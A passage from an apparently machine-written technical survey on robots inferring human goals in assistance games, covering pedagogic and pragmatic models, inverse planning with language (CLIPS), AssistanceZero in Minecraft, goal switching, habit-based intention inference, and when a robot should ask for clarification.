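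The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't. The labels may have affected both the ratings and how people played. Even so, many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always chose the ingredients that would eliminate the wrong recipes fastest. If many people do this, they teach even when the robot isn't expecting it, at least in a two-move game.

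### The block-building example

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the search for a fixed point with a short chain of models:

1. A person acting alone chooses whatever advances the goal and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot updates its belief on the assumption that it is watching such a person.
3. A pedagogic person predicts how the literal robot will respond to each action, and picks the action with the best joint result.
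4. A pragmatic robot updates its belief on the assumption that it is watching this pedagogic person.

Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real task. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what the person does.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks, but the person can't tell the robot which shape they want. The person has placed the first block and the robot has put another on top, which fits both shapes. Each has one block left to place. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

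Suppose the person wants the low shape and the robot's prior probability for it is $b$. The person puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person acting alone would certainly do this for the low shape. For the tall shape, such a person would do it half the time, because both positions need filling and the order doesn't matter. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's new belief in the low shape is

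$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Assuming the person is less rational lowers the belief further, and no other assumption about rationality can raise it. Lazarski (2026) proved such a bound a few months earlier in a Princeton thesis, *One Step to Alignment*.

With $b = 0.2$, the ceiling is $0.4/1.2$, or one third. The literal robot still rates the tall shape as twice as likely, so it puts the last block on top, completing the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The robot therefore builds the wrong shape whatever the person does, and the same happens for any $b$ below one third, because the ceiling is then below one half.

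More generally, if an action is one of $k$ equally good choices for the true goal and one of $m$ for the only other goal, the ceiling is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. If the two goals have the same set of best actions, a literal robot learns nothing.

The result depends on the person having only one informative action left. In a longer task, a second independent action of the same kind would bring the literal robot from one third to even odds, and a third action would take it past even odds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also exclude odd behaviour, such as putting a block on the far side of the table, because it is very unlikely under either goal, and they note that a robot would typically respond to it by doing nothing. But a real person who saw the robot reaching for the wrong spot would presumably do something like this.

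### How the pragmatic robot escapes

The pragmatic robot asks which block a pedagogic person would place if the robot beside them were literal and sometimes made mistakes. If the imagined robot chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1 and $b = 0.2$, it responds to a side block with another side block 34% of the time. It responds to a top block with a second one 12% of the time. The pedagogic person can therefore expect these scores:

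| Person's block | Person wants low shape | Person wants tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because that shows the literal robot exactly what to do. So a person who starts at the side must want the low shape. The pragmatic robot becomes certain of this as the person's assumed rationality increases, and it puts the last block at the side. This works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

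The argument works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never made any, it would finish the tall shape after either block. A person who wanted the tall shape would get it wherever they started, and a person who wanted the low shape would never get it, so neither would have a reason to signal. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference between the two scores shrinks exponentially, so the person must be rational enough to act on a smaller difference.

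The pragmatic robot can still fail when the person is moderately rational. With the same formulas and $b = 0.2$, its belief in the low shape after a side block is about 0.31 if the person's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. At β = 1, it would also build the wrong shape.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning optimally solves the whole assistance game under two conditions. Games that meet both are called *action-separable*.

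- Every goal has at least one signalling action, meaning an action that is best for a pedagogic person with that goal and not for one with any other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

In the proof, a signalling action reveals the goal, so the robot then acts as a fully informed partner would. Because signalling does not reduce the team's reward, the team achieves the best result possible with full information, which no pair of policies can beat. The proof assumes that both players are perfectly rational in the limit.

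The block example meets both conditions, since side means low, top means tall, and either start can still earn the full 2 points. An algorithm can check the conditions and compute the solution in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. If the conditions fail, the algorithm reports that and returns no policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validated their results without participants, by computing the two robots' beliefs in the block example over a range of priors and rationality levels.

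The first condition is hard to meet when the robot has to infer a set of weights. Each goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than actions, but a weight on quiet can take any value from 0 to 1. A designer could get round this by grouping the weights by the plan they favour, so that the parent has only a few things to signal. The second condition would fail if the clearest way to ask for a quick dinner were to switch on the food processor briefly, which could wake the child.

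### When the person can't see what the robot believes

A parent can't read a probability distribution off a robot's face. In 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped the assumption that the person knows the robot's belief. Their simulated person estimates it with a *particle filter*, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses and favouring those that fit the evidence. The person starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief and revises them every turn:

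1. Update each guess as the robot would update its belief after the latest actions.
2. Multiply the weight of each guess by the probability that a robot with that belief would have done what the robot just did.
3. Copy the guesses with high weights and drop those with low ones, keeping 100 in total.

For example, if the robot starts chopping spinach, a person who wants soup will think it more likely that the robot believes the goal is salad, and can see that it needs correcting.

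Even with this change, the robot still uses its actual belief in place of the person's estimate when it chooses its own actions and interprets the person's. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that the belief and the estimate will eventually agree.

The tests used ChefWorld, with up to ten recipes and six ingredients, and a grid where the person and robot collect rewards from places the person likes or dislikes. The simulated person had β = 1, each run lasted 200 steps, and the results are averages of ten runs. The comparison methods were two versions of Malik and colleagues' algorithm, one of which allowed for a noisy person, and a method that learns from several agents' behaviour at once. The new method gave the robot the highest belief in the person's true preference in ChefWorld and the smallest error in the grid. It also earned the most reward in the larger kitchens.

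In a further test, the person started with a wrong estimate of the robot's belief, and Li and colleagues varied β. The estimate settled after about 80 steps with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1, but never settled with β = 0.5. Even a correct estimate didn't guarantee that the robot had learned the right preference, and the robot ended up less sure of the right preference with β = 10 than with β = 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people take fewer pedagogic actions. That is hard to reconcile with the ChefWorld table above, where success rises steadily with β, so the effect may come from this algorithm or from the small number of runs.

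The simulated people chose their actions using the same kind of formula the robot used to interpret them, which favours the method. Also, 260 steps is a long time for a parent to wait before knowing what the robot has inferred.

### People who act literally

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, treating a teacher as someone acting alone or treating someone acting alone as a teacher. They prove that in any game where person and robot share one payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

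1. pedagogic person, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pragmatic robot

Each step in the ranking has a short proof. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. The second pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because a pedagogic person improves on what a literal person would achieve with that robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a literal person with a pragmatic robot comes last.

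The block example shows what this means in practice. Suppose $b = 0.2$ and people really do want the low shape 20% of the time. If both players are otherwise perfectly rational, the team builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person signals | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot fails with people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side, because it takes that as a request for the low shape. In this example, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of people signal.

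Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Any colour could be safe or dangerous, and the robot had to infer which were which. Half the ranking held up, in that a literal robot did significantly better with people who were trying to teach than a pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. But with people who *were* trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one.

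In simulation, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot with pedagogic people, so the real teachers must have differed from the simulated ones. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the real teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) found one such departure in a different task, where most untrained teachers varied the direction of their inputs but not the size, and so failed to improve their strategy.

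A more accurate model of people may not help a robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted the teachers' actions much more accurately, but its inferences didn't improve. They show that a model can predict actions better and still infer goals worse, because inference depends only on how the probabilities of actions compare between goals, not on getting every probability right. They suggest making robots that are easier to teach. Simulations by Malik and colleagues also cast doubt on the value of a better model. When the simulated person acted alone and noisily, the team got the recipe right only 36% to 48% of the time, whichever model of the person the robot had used in training.

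### What would settle the dispute

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is worth having even if its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more to what the person does. The person may be unable to correct a literal robot with a strong prior, but would have some way to change the outcome with a pragmatic one. They argue for this but don't test it.

The block example gives the reply some support when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot starts with $b = 0.2$, but people want the low shape half the time. The literal robot is right only 50% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time with people who ignore it and 100% of the time with people who signal. With people who ignore it, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one whenever they want the low shape more than a third of the time. This doesn't contradict Milli and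 Dragan's proof, which assumes that each robot is the best possible response to the person it expects, because a robot with a wrong prior isn't. The choice between the two robots therefore depends on how often people signal and how far the robot's prior is from the truth.

The existing experiments measure neither of these well. The teachers in Milli and Dragan's data were showing another person what to do, and never saw a robot misunderstand them. Malik and colleagues' participants did interact with a robot, but knew in advance which kind it was. A better experiment would have people work repeatedly with each robot without knowing which was which, and would give the robot a misleading prior in some tasks. It would record how often people chose the signalling action, whether they did so more after the robot made a mistake, and how often the team reached the right result.

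If people soon learned to start on top when they wanted the tall shape, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice even with a good prior. If they kept placing blocks in whatever order was convenient, the pragmatic robot would be worth using only where its prior was likely to be badly wrong. The tasks should also vary in length, because a literal robot that sees several informative actions can recover from a bad prior without assuming anyone is teaching it.

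## Following goals through a long task

A longer task gives the robot more actions to learn from, but the early ones often reveal little about the person's goal. A parent who starts by chopping vegetables could be making a salad or a stew. If the first six steps of two recipes are the same, a robot that watches all six still has no reason to favour either, and the parent has done six steps without much help.

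### What many steps add

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that many real tasks overlap in this way. People also switch back and forth between jobs they mean to finish. Suppose the parent alternates between making soup and tomorrow's packed lunch, and each action is four times as likely under the goal it serves as under the other. A robot that assumes the parent has only one goal will favour soup, return to even odds, then favour soup again, without ever concluding that the parent wants both. The designer can list "soup and packed lunch" as a single goal, but ten possible jobs can form 1,023 combinations.

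Longer plans also contain more mistakes. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a robot cook with simulated people, some of whom had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. The tasks took about 29 steps, split between person and robot. At that error rate, a person who takes 14 steps has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake, so a robot that drops a goal after one unsuitable action will often drop the right goal.

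The robot can make mistakes too, and an early one affects everything that follows. *MindZero* (2026) describes a dilemma for a helper that watches somebody assemble coloured blocks. If it infers the goal late, little of the task is left to speed up. If it commits early to the wrong goal, changing course can incur large penalties. A wrong action can also hide the error. Suppose the robot purées the tomatoes and the parent, who wanted a salad, gives up and makes soup. The parent's later actions all fit soup, so the robot's guess that the parent wanted soup looks correct.

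### Why exact planning is out of reach

A robot that plans ahead has to decide how it would respond to everything the person might do. Suppose the robot and the person each have three possible actions, and the robot moves first. With two turns each, the robot has to choose an opening move and a reply to each of the person's three actions, so it has $3^4$, or 81, possible plans. With three turns each it has $3^{13}$, about 1.6 million, and with four it has $3^{40}$, about 12 billion billion.

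Extra goals make the belief more complicated. If the robot rounds each goal's probability to the nearest tenth, it can hold 11 different beliefs about two goals, 3,003 about six and more than 600 million about thirty. The best action may differ from one belief to another.

Better algorithms can avoid much of this work, but probably not all of it. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) shows that the time needed to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the planner can see the whole state. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden, which means that computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving it and don't expect to find one. Assistance remains PSPACE-complete even if only the person's goal is hidden and every action has a predictable result.

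The assistance game adds another difficulty because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, the meaning of an action depends on the person's entire policy. Designers usually simplify the game by fixing a model of the person in advance and finding an approximate solution to the rest.

### Inverse planning from actions and words

*Inverse planning* infers a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extend it to spoken instructions with a system called CLIPS. The system assumes that the person has a plan for both partners in mind, carries out their own part and sometimes says a little of it aloud. It works as follows:

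1. For each possible goal $g$, a planner estimates $Q_g$, the remaining cost of reaching that goal after each combination of human and robot actions.
2. CLIPS uses noisily rational choice to work out how likely the person's action was under each goal. Lower costs are better here, so the probability is proportional to $\exp(-\beta Q_g)$.
3. It picks out the notable actions in each plan, such as handing over a key, and forms short commands from them. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to express each command in the words they used.
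4. CLIPS multiplies the probabilities of the action and the words by its previous belief.
5. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost under the new belief.

If $u$ is what the person said, the last two steps are

$$b'(g) \propto b(g)\, P(a^H \mid s, g)\, P(u \mid s, g)$$

$$a^R = \arg\min_{a}\ \sum_g b'(g)\, Q_g(s, a^H, a)$$

(CLIPS also allows for uncertainty about β, which these formulas leave out.)

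The robot updates its estimate of the person's goals using only the person's actions, not its own. Otherwise it could stand still for a while and infer from its own inaction that the person wants something that needs no help.

### Which red key?

One test problem takes place in a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" even though there are three red keys.

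As a fictional example, suppose the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want the yellow gem or one other gem. The person's steps so far are twice as likely if they want the yellow gem. The language model assigns the request a probability of 0.2 under the plan for the yellow gem, because that plan includes a handover of a red key, and 0.01 under the other plan, which needs no red key. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives odds of 2 × 20, or 40 to 1, in favor of the yellow gem, a probability of about 98%.

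The words alone fit all three keys equally well, but the plan for the yellow gem uses Key 2, so CLIPS picks up Key 2. The same reasoning can fill in details that an instruction leaves out. In a household problem, for example, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so a helpful robot should bring three of each.

CLIPS can also act sensibly without settling on one goal. In another puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. Only Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green one. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance the goal is the blue gem and a 40% chance it is the green one. Opening Door 2 leaves 5 steps if the goal is blue but 20 if it is green, while opening Door 3 leaves 8 steps either way. The expected number of remaining steps is 11 for Door 2 and 8 for Door 3, so the robot opens Door 3. A robot that planned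 only for the most likely goal would open Door 2.

The supplement to *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* compares the expected-cost rule with one that picks a goal at random, weighted by how likely each goal seems, and follows the best plan for that goal. The random rule is less safe because it can put another likely goal out of reach. But in the one puzzle where CLIPS misjudged the goal, the random rule sometimes chose the right one by luck, while the expected-cost rule failed.

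The expected-cost rule has a blind spot, because it scores each action as if the robot will know the goal from the next step on. It therefore sees no value in an action that would only reveal the goal, and it would never ask a question. (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats clarifying questions as moves in an assistance game.)

### How well CLIPS did

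Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the robot had to choose among 6 to 12 possible tasks. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's.

| Method | True goal, puzzles | Plan length, puzzles | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
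|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Instruction taken literally | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

A robot that ignored all the evidence would give each of the four gems a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone were almost useless in the puzzles. They were much more useful combined with an instruction, because the actions and the instruction ruled out different possibilities. A robot couldn't be sure of the answer to some of the problems, so 1.00 wasn't achievable.

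One hundred people also judged 15 puzzles each. They gave the true goal a probability of 0.67 on average, slightly less than CLIPS did, and their opinions about how the robot should help had a correlation of 0.96 with its choices. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, did badly, but it saw only the final picture of each puzzle and gave one answer. It is also several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

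These people judged the puzzles as observers and received no help themselves. CLIPS did help a simulated person, but that person followed a plan for both partners, just as CLIPS assumes. The researchers also wrote the problems to include the kinds of ambiguity CLIPS is meant to resolve. They froze its belief after the last instruction, so the tests don't show how well it would revise that belief during a long task. *NOPA* (2023) addresses this with a household assistant that infers the goal again and chooses a new helping action at every step.

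Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that CLIPS will stop working when there are too many goals, plans and commands to check one by one. A robot can instead consider only goals that make sense in the current scene. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this for robot arms that people steer with a joystick, using a particle filter to keep a changing set of likely goals. The robot's help is useful only if the set includes the true goal, but the person's input can override the robot.

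### Predicting the builder in Minecraft

The building task by Laidlaw and colleagues has far too many possible goals to list. The player sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. A house can fill up to 9 × 8 × 8 positions, each with one of ten block types (including air). There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment.

The assistant, AssistanceZero, predicts which type of block belongs in each position. It estimates ten probabilities for each of the grid's 1,100 positions, or 11,000 in total, instead of one for each of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Because it predicts each position separately, it can't represent a belief such as "the walls are either all brick or all wood", but it can revise its predictions for the remaining positions once the player has placed a few bricks.

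Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability $p$, placing it earns an average of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points. A 60% guess gains 0.2 points on average and a 40% guess loses 0.2, so an uncertain assistant does better to wait or work on something else. Digging out the foundation requires much less knowledge of the house than adding decorations.

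AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and how each move will be scored. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor whether a block will earn a point, so its neural network learns to predict both from simulated games. During training, each decision works like this:

1. The network reads the history of the game and suggests promising actions for the assistant.
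2. For an action it wants to examine, the search draws a likely human response from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the points by averaging over the blocks that might belong in each position.
4. It repeats this for further moves, then uses the network's estimate of the points still to come.
5. After many such simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search examined most often, and the network learns to suggest those actions sooner.

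The search mattered mainly for training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off after training, the network did just as well. Memory mattered much more, since a version that couldn't remember earlier steps contributed nothing to the house.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method that learns from rewards without predicting the goal or planning ahead. Its best version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. They suggest that PPO learned to place very few blocks because most of the ones it placed early on were wrong.

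### Which model of the person to train with

The assistant learned by playing thousands of games with a simulated person, so the quality of the simulation mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of this simulated person. Two chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these approximated noisily rational choice. Both built much faster than real players, predicted real players' actions poorly, and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best assistants came from training with a model that combined the two approaches, searching for rewarding actions but staying close to what people usually do. This model finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real players.

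Noisy rationality, the standard formula for human choice, may be accurate enough for a single choice between dinners. Over hundreds of steps, however, a noisily rational model can predict individual actions badly, even if the time it takes to finish the house is of the right order of magnitude. The better models needed only 18 recorded games from five people, so a designer may not have to collect much data.

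### Results with simulated and real players

Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model as the player to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common AI training methods. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. The other started from the first assistant's model and then learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House finished | Player's actions | Built by assistant |
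|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Predicting the player's next action is a poor way to help, because the player is about to take that action anyway. AssistanceZero could work on a different part of the house.

Sixteen real people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders and without knowing which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections: after a player broke one or two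 wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

That is good evidence that an assistant can help real people without a list of goals, but it is weaker evidence about robots. A misplaced Minecraft block takes one action to remove, and every block counts equally. The players had no reason to care how the house was built, so the assistant had to infer their goal but not how they weighed different objectives. The blueprint was also fixed, so the players could not change their minds about what to build.

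### When the goal changes midway

A robot that assumes a person's goal never changes is slow to notice a change of plan. Suppose the parent takes five steps towards a salad, each four times as likely when the goal is a salad as when it is a smoothie. Starting from even odds, the robot reaches 1,024 to 1 in favour of salad. If the parent then decides on a smoothie, the robot must see five equally clear steps towards it just to return to even odds.

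A common remedy assumes a small chance of a switch at every step. Before each update, the robot moves a little of its belief to the other goals:

$$b^-(g') = \sum_g P(g' \mid g)\, b(g)$$

With a 5% chance of switching goals in either direction, two actions toward making a smoothie are enough to raise the robot's belief that the parent wants a smoothie to 57%. The disadvantage is that the robot gradually discounts old evidence even when the parent hasn't changed goals.

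Ghose and colleagues object that methods of this kind also can't tell which earlier steps are still useful. Berries that the parent fetched for a smoothie will do just as well in a parfait. Their robot has a bank of known ways to make each recipe, and handles a change as follows:

1. It keeps up to three lists of past human actions that may still matter, and adds each new action to all of them.
2. It checks whether any known plan could explain at least one list. If none could, it infers that the goal has changed.
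3. It then removes old actions from the history, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until one recipe could explain what is left together with the new action.
4. It looks three steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with many of the remaining recipes.

The last step also helps the robot learn. Each job in this kitchen can be done only once, so if the robot does the jobs that suit many recipes, the parent is left with jobs that suit only a few. Rinsing the lettuce made little progress on dinner, but it could now be a good way to find out what the parent wants.

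Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with the simulated person free to abandon the first recipe for the second. When people changed goals, the robot identified the right recipe sooner than the comparison methods did, and the team needed fewer extra steps. The robot still did better when people also made mistakes. When people kept to one goal, it stopped guessing wrongly around the middle of the task, at about the same point as a method with a fixed chance of switching.

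The researchers also ran the method on a physical robot, with one of them as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie but then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised the change and fetched oatmeal for a parfait. Because this was a single demonstration by someone who knew the system, it shows only that the system can run.

The simulations allowed at most one change of goal. A parent who alternates between making soup and packing a lunch might look like someone who keeps changing their mind, and the experiments don't cover repeated changes. The robot also needs a complete list of recipes, and neither partner is allowed to wait, although waiting was one of the clearest signals in the cooking games with pedagogic people.

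### When a choice breaks a habit

An action that doesn't fit the expected plan may mean that the person has a new goal, or that they have forgotten something. Ghose and colleagues' robot follows the new goal. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long Short-Term Intention within Human Daily Behaviors*, want a robot to also consider whether the person has forgotten something. In their example, a woman starts cooking at a time when she normally leaves for work. If the robot simply helps her cook, she may miss work.

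They distinguish a *short-term intention*, which is the purpose of what she is doing now, from a *long-term intention*, which the robot predicts from her routines. The robot signals a conflict when the difference between the two exceeds a threshold:

$$D(I^{\text{long}}, I^{\text{short}}) > \delta$$

In practice it predicts five plausible long-term intentions and asks whether she has missed something if her present activity resembles none of them. This takes more than a fortnight of observations of each person, according to Sun and colleagues. (A system called GAP also learns household routines.)

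They first trained their model on days that ChatGPT generated for 19 personalities, then adapted it to eight test participants, four simulated and four real people who acted out their routines in a virtual flat. For six participants, the list of five included the recorded intention 74% to 96% of the time. For the other two, one simulated and one real, it did so only 52% and 50% of the time. If every miss led to a reminder, the robot would question about half of what these two did. Even with 90% accuracy, someone who does thirty things a day could expect three needless reminders.

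The experiment measured how well the robot predicted intentions, but didn't test whether the robot's warnings were right or whether anyone wanted them. A better predictor would reduce false alarms, but it still couldn't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception.

Suppose the woman leaves for work by eight on 95 weekdays out of 100. On one of the other five she forgets the time, and on four she has a day off or a sick child. If she is cooking at eight, the chance that she has forgotten is one in five. That chance would be the same if she left on time 99% of the time with the same mix of exceptions, because a stronger habit makes an exception more surprising but not more likely to be a mistake.

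On these numbers, a brief reminder is still worth giving if missing work by accident is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. Refusing to help with the cooking would need a much stronger justification, because it would spoil four mornings when the person meant to miss work for every one it saved.

Habits justify more doubt when other evidence suggests that the person lacks a relevant fact. Sun and colleagues also mention someone who is absorbed in cooking and forgets an appointment with a friend. She made the appointment herself, so it is better evidence of what she wants than a pattern the robot found in her mornings. Doubt is also more reasonable if the consequences will be hard to undo and she still has time to act.

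There are strong reasons not to give habits more authority than that. Sun and colleagues treat long-term patterns as reflecting a person's values, but many routines reflect an employer's timetable, a lack of money or inertia. If someone who has eaten dessert every night for ten years starts a diet today, the diet may express their values better than the old habit does, but a robot that relies on the habit will still offer them ice cream. The robot's reminders could also distort its data. If people give in to them, their routines will look even more regular, and the robot will become more confident that exceptions are mistakes.

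A robot can help people who forget things without treating their habits as instructions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person with limited memory and has an AI system decide whether to step in and which past observation to remind them of. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that infers people's biases as well as their rewards, and gives advice they are free to ignore. In the kitchen, the robot could tell the woman that it is five to eight and go on chopping the onions. If she had forgotten the time, she will probably leave. If she keeps cooking, the robot has good evidence that she means to and doesn't need to remind her again.

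## Deciding whether to act, ask or defer

Answering a question takes longer than hearing a brief reminder about the time, and a robot that asked about every uncertain step would soon make cooking with it more trouble than cooking alone. CLIPS asks too little, because its rule for choosing actions gives no weight to gaining information. A robot can avoid both problems by asking only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of the interruption.

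### What a question is worth

Suppose again that the parent's weight on speed is either 0.8 or 0.2. The right plan is A in the first case and B in the second. Either way, the right plan is worth 8.4 to the parent and the wrong one 3.6. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier weight, a robot that acts on it can expect

$$8.4p + 3.6(1-p) = 8.4 - 4.8(1-p)$$

A robot that asks and gets a truthful answer always picks the right plan, so it can expect 8.4 minus the cost of the interruption, $c$. It should ask when

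$$c < 4.8(1-p)$$

In words, the question is worth 4.8 times the probability of being wrong. That is 2.4 at even odds. After the parent has picked plan A once and the robot's confidence has risen to 92%, it is about 0.4. With an interruption cost of 0.5, the options compare like this:

| Probability of the likelier weight | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
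| 0.92 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The penalty for asking, $c$, is hard to set. It has to be on the same scale as the plans' scores, so somebody must decide how much worse dinner may be to spare a moment of the parent's attention. It also varies over the evening, from low while the parent is already talking to the robot to high while the parent is lifting a pan of hot oil. If the robot speaks aloud, part of $c$ is the noise, which counts against the quiet objective.

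The same reasoning works for any set of plans and answers. If $o$ is the answer and $U(a)$ is the value of plan $a$, the value of asking before subtracting the cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero if no possible answer would change the plan, such as when plan B is best for every speed weight the robot considers likely. The robot therefore has little reason to ask just because it is uncertain.

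### When the answer may be wrong

A distracted parent may give the wrong answer. If answers are right with probability $r$, the question is worth $4.8(r-p)$ when $r$ is greater than $p$, and nothing otherwise. When the two plans are equally likely, an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 1.92 instead of 2.4. But if the robot is already 92% sure of plan A, the same answer is worth nothing, because plan A would still be slightly more likely even if the parent said "plan B".

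Several unreliable answers can be worth more together than separately. With β = 0.5, the parent picks the better of A and B about 92% of the time. After one choice of A, a second choice can't change the plan, since a choice of B would only return the robot to even odds. Two more choices would together be worth about 0.3, because two choices of B in a row would make the robot switch. A robot that values questions one at a time can therefore overlook a short series that is worth asking. (This assumes that the parent's mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the parent has misunderstood the question.)

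### Mistakes that last

A wrong dinner has a loss of 4.8. For a mistake with loss $L$, the robot should ask whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds $c/L$. With $c = 0.5$ and $L = 4.8$, that is about 10%. If the parent can stop the food processor after a few seconds and lose only 0.8, the threshold is above 60%, so the robot may as well start and let the parent object. If the mistake can't be undone and is ten times as bad as a wrong dinner, the threshold is about 1%. Fern and colleagues' ban on pouring was a cruder way to deal with irreversible mistakes.

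An irreversible action also ends the robot's chance to learn without asking. Suppose the robot is at even odds and can rinse lettuce for ten minutes, with a delay penalty of 0.2. There is an 80% chance that the parent will do something in that time that settles the matter. If the parent doesn't, the robot asks. This plan is worth 8.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 8.1, compared with 7.9 for asking at once.

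An answer is worth more when the robot can use it repeatedly. If the same weights will apply to ten dinners, a question worth 0.4 tonight is worth 4.0 over all ten, or about 2.6 if γ is 0.9 per evening. A robot that is 92% confident should then ask on the first evening, even though it shouldn't ask about a single dinner. This assumes that the robot would otherwise repeat its mistake every night. If the parent would complain after the first noisy dinner, asking prevents only one evening's loss.

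Answers also go out of date. Suppose the robot knows the weights today, but there is a 2% chance each evening that they switch. After six evenings, the robot has an 11% chance of being wrong, which is high enough to make asking again worthwhile even if the answer only helps with one dinner.

### Calibrated requests for help

These sums use probabilities that a real robot may get badly wrong. Many robots now plan with language models, and a model that assigns 92% to its preferred action may be right much less often than that. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. A language model planner considers several possible next actions, and KnowNo keeps a subset of them. The robot acts if the subset contains only one action and asks for help if it contains more.

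KnowNo chooses the subset by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases. A simple version works as follows:

1. Collect 99 situations in which the right action is known, and record the confidence the model gave to that action in each.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the tenth lowest as the cut-off.
3. In a new situation, keep every action whose confidence is at or above the cut-off.

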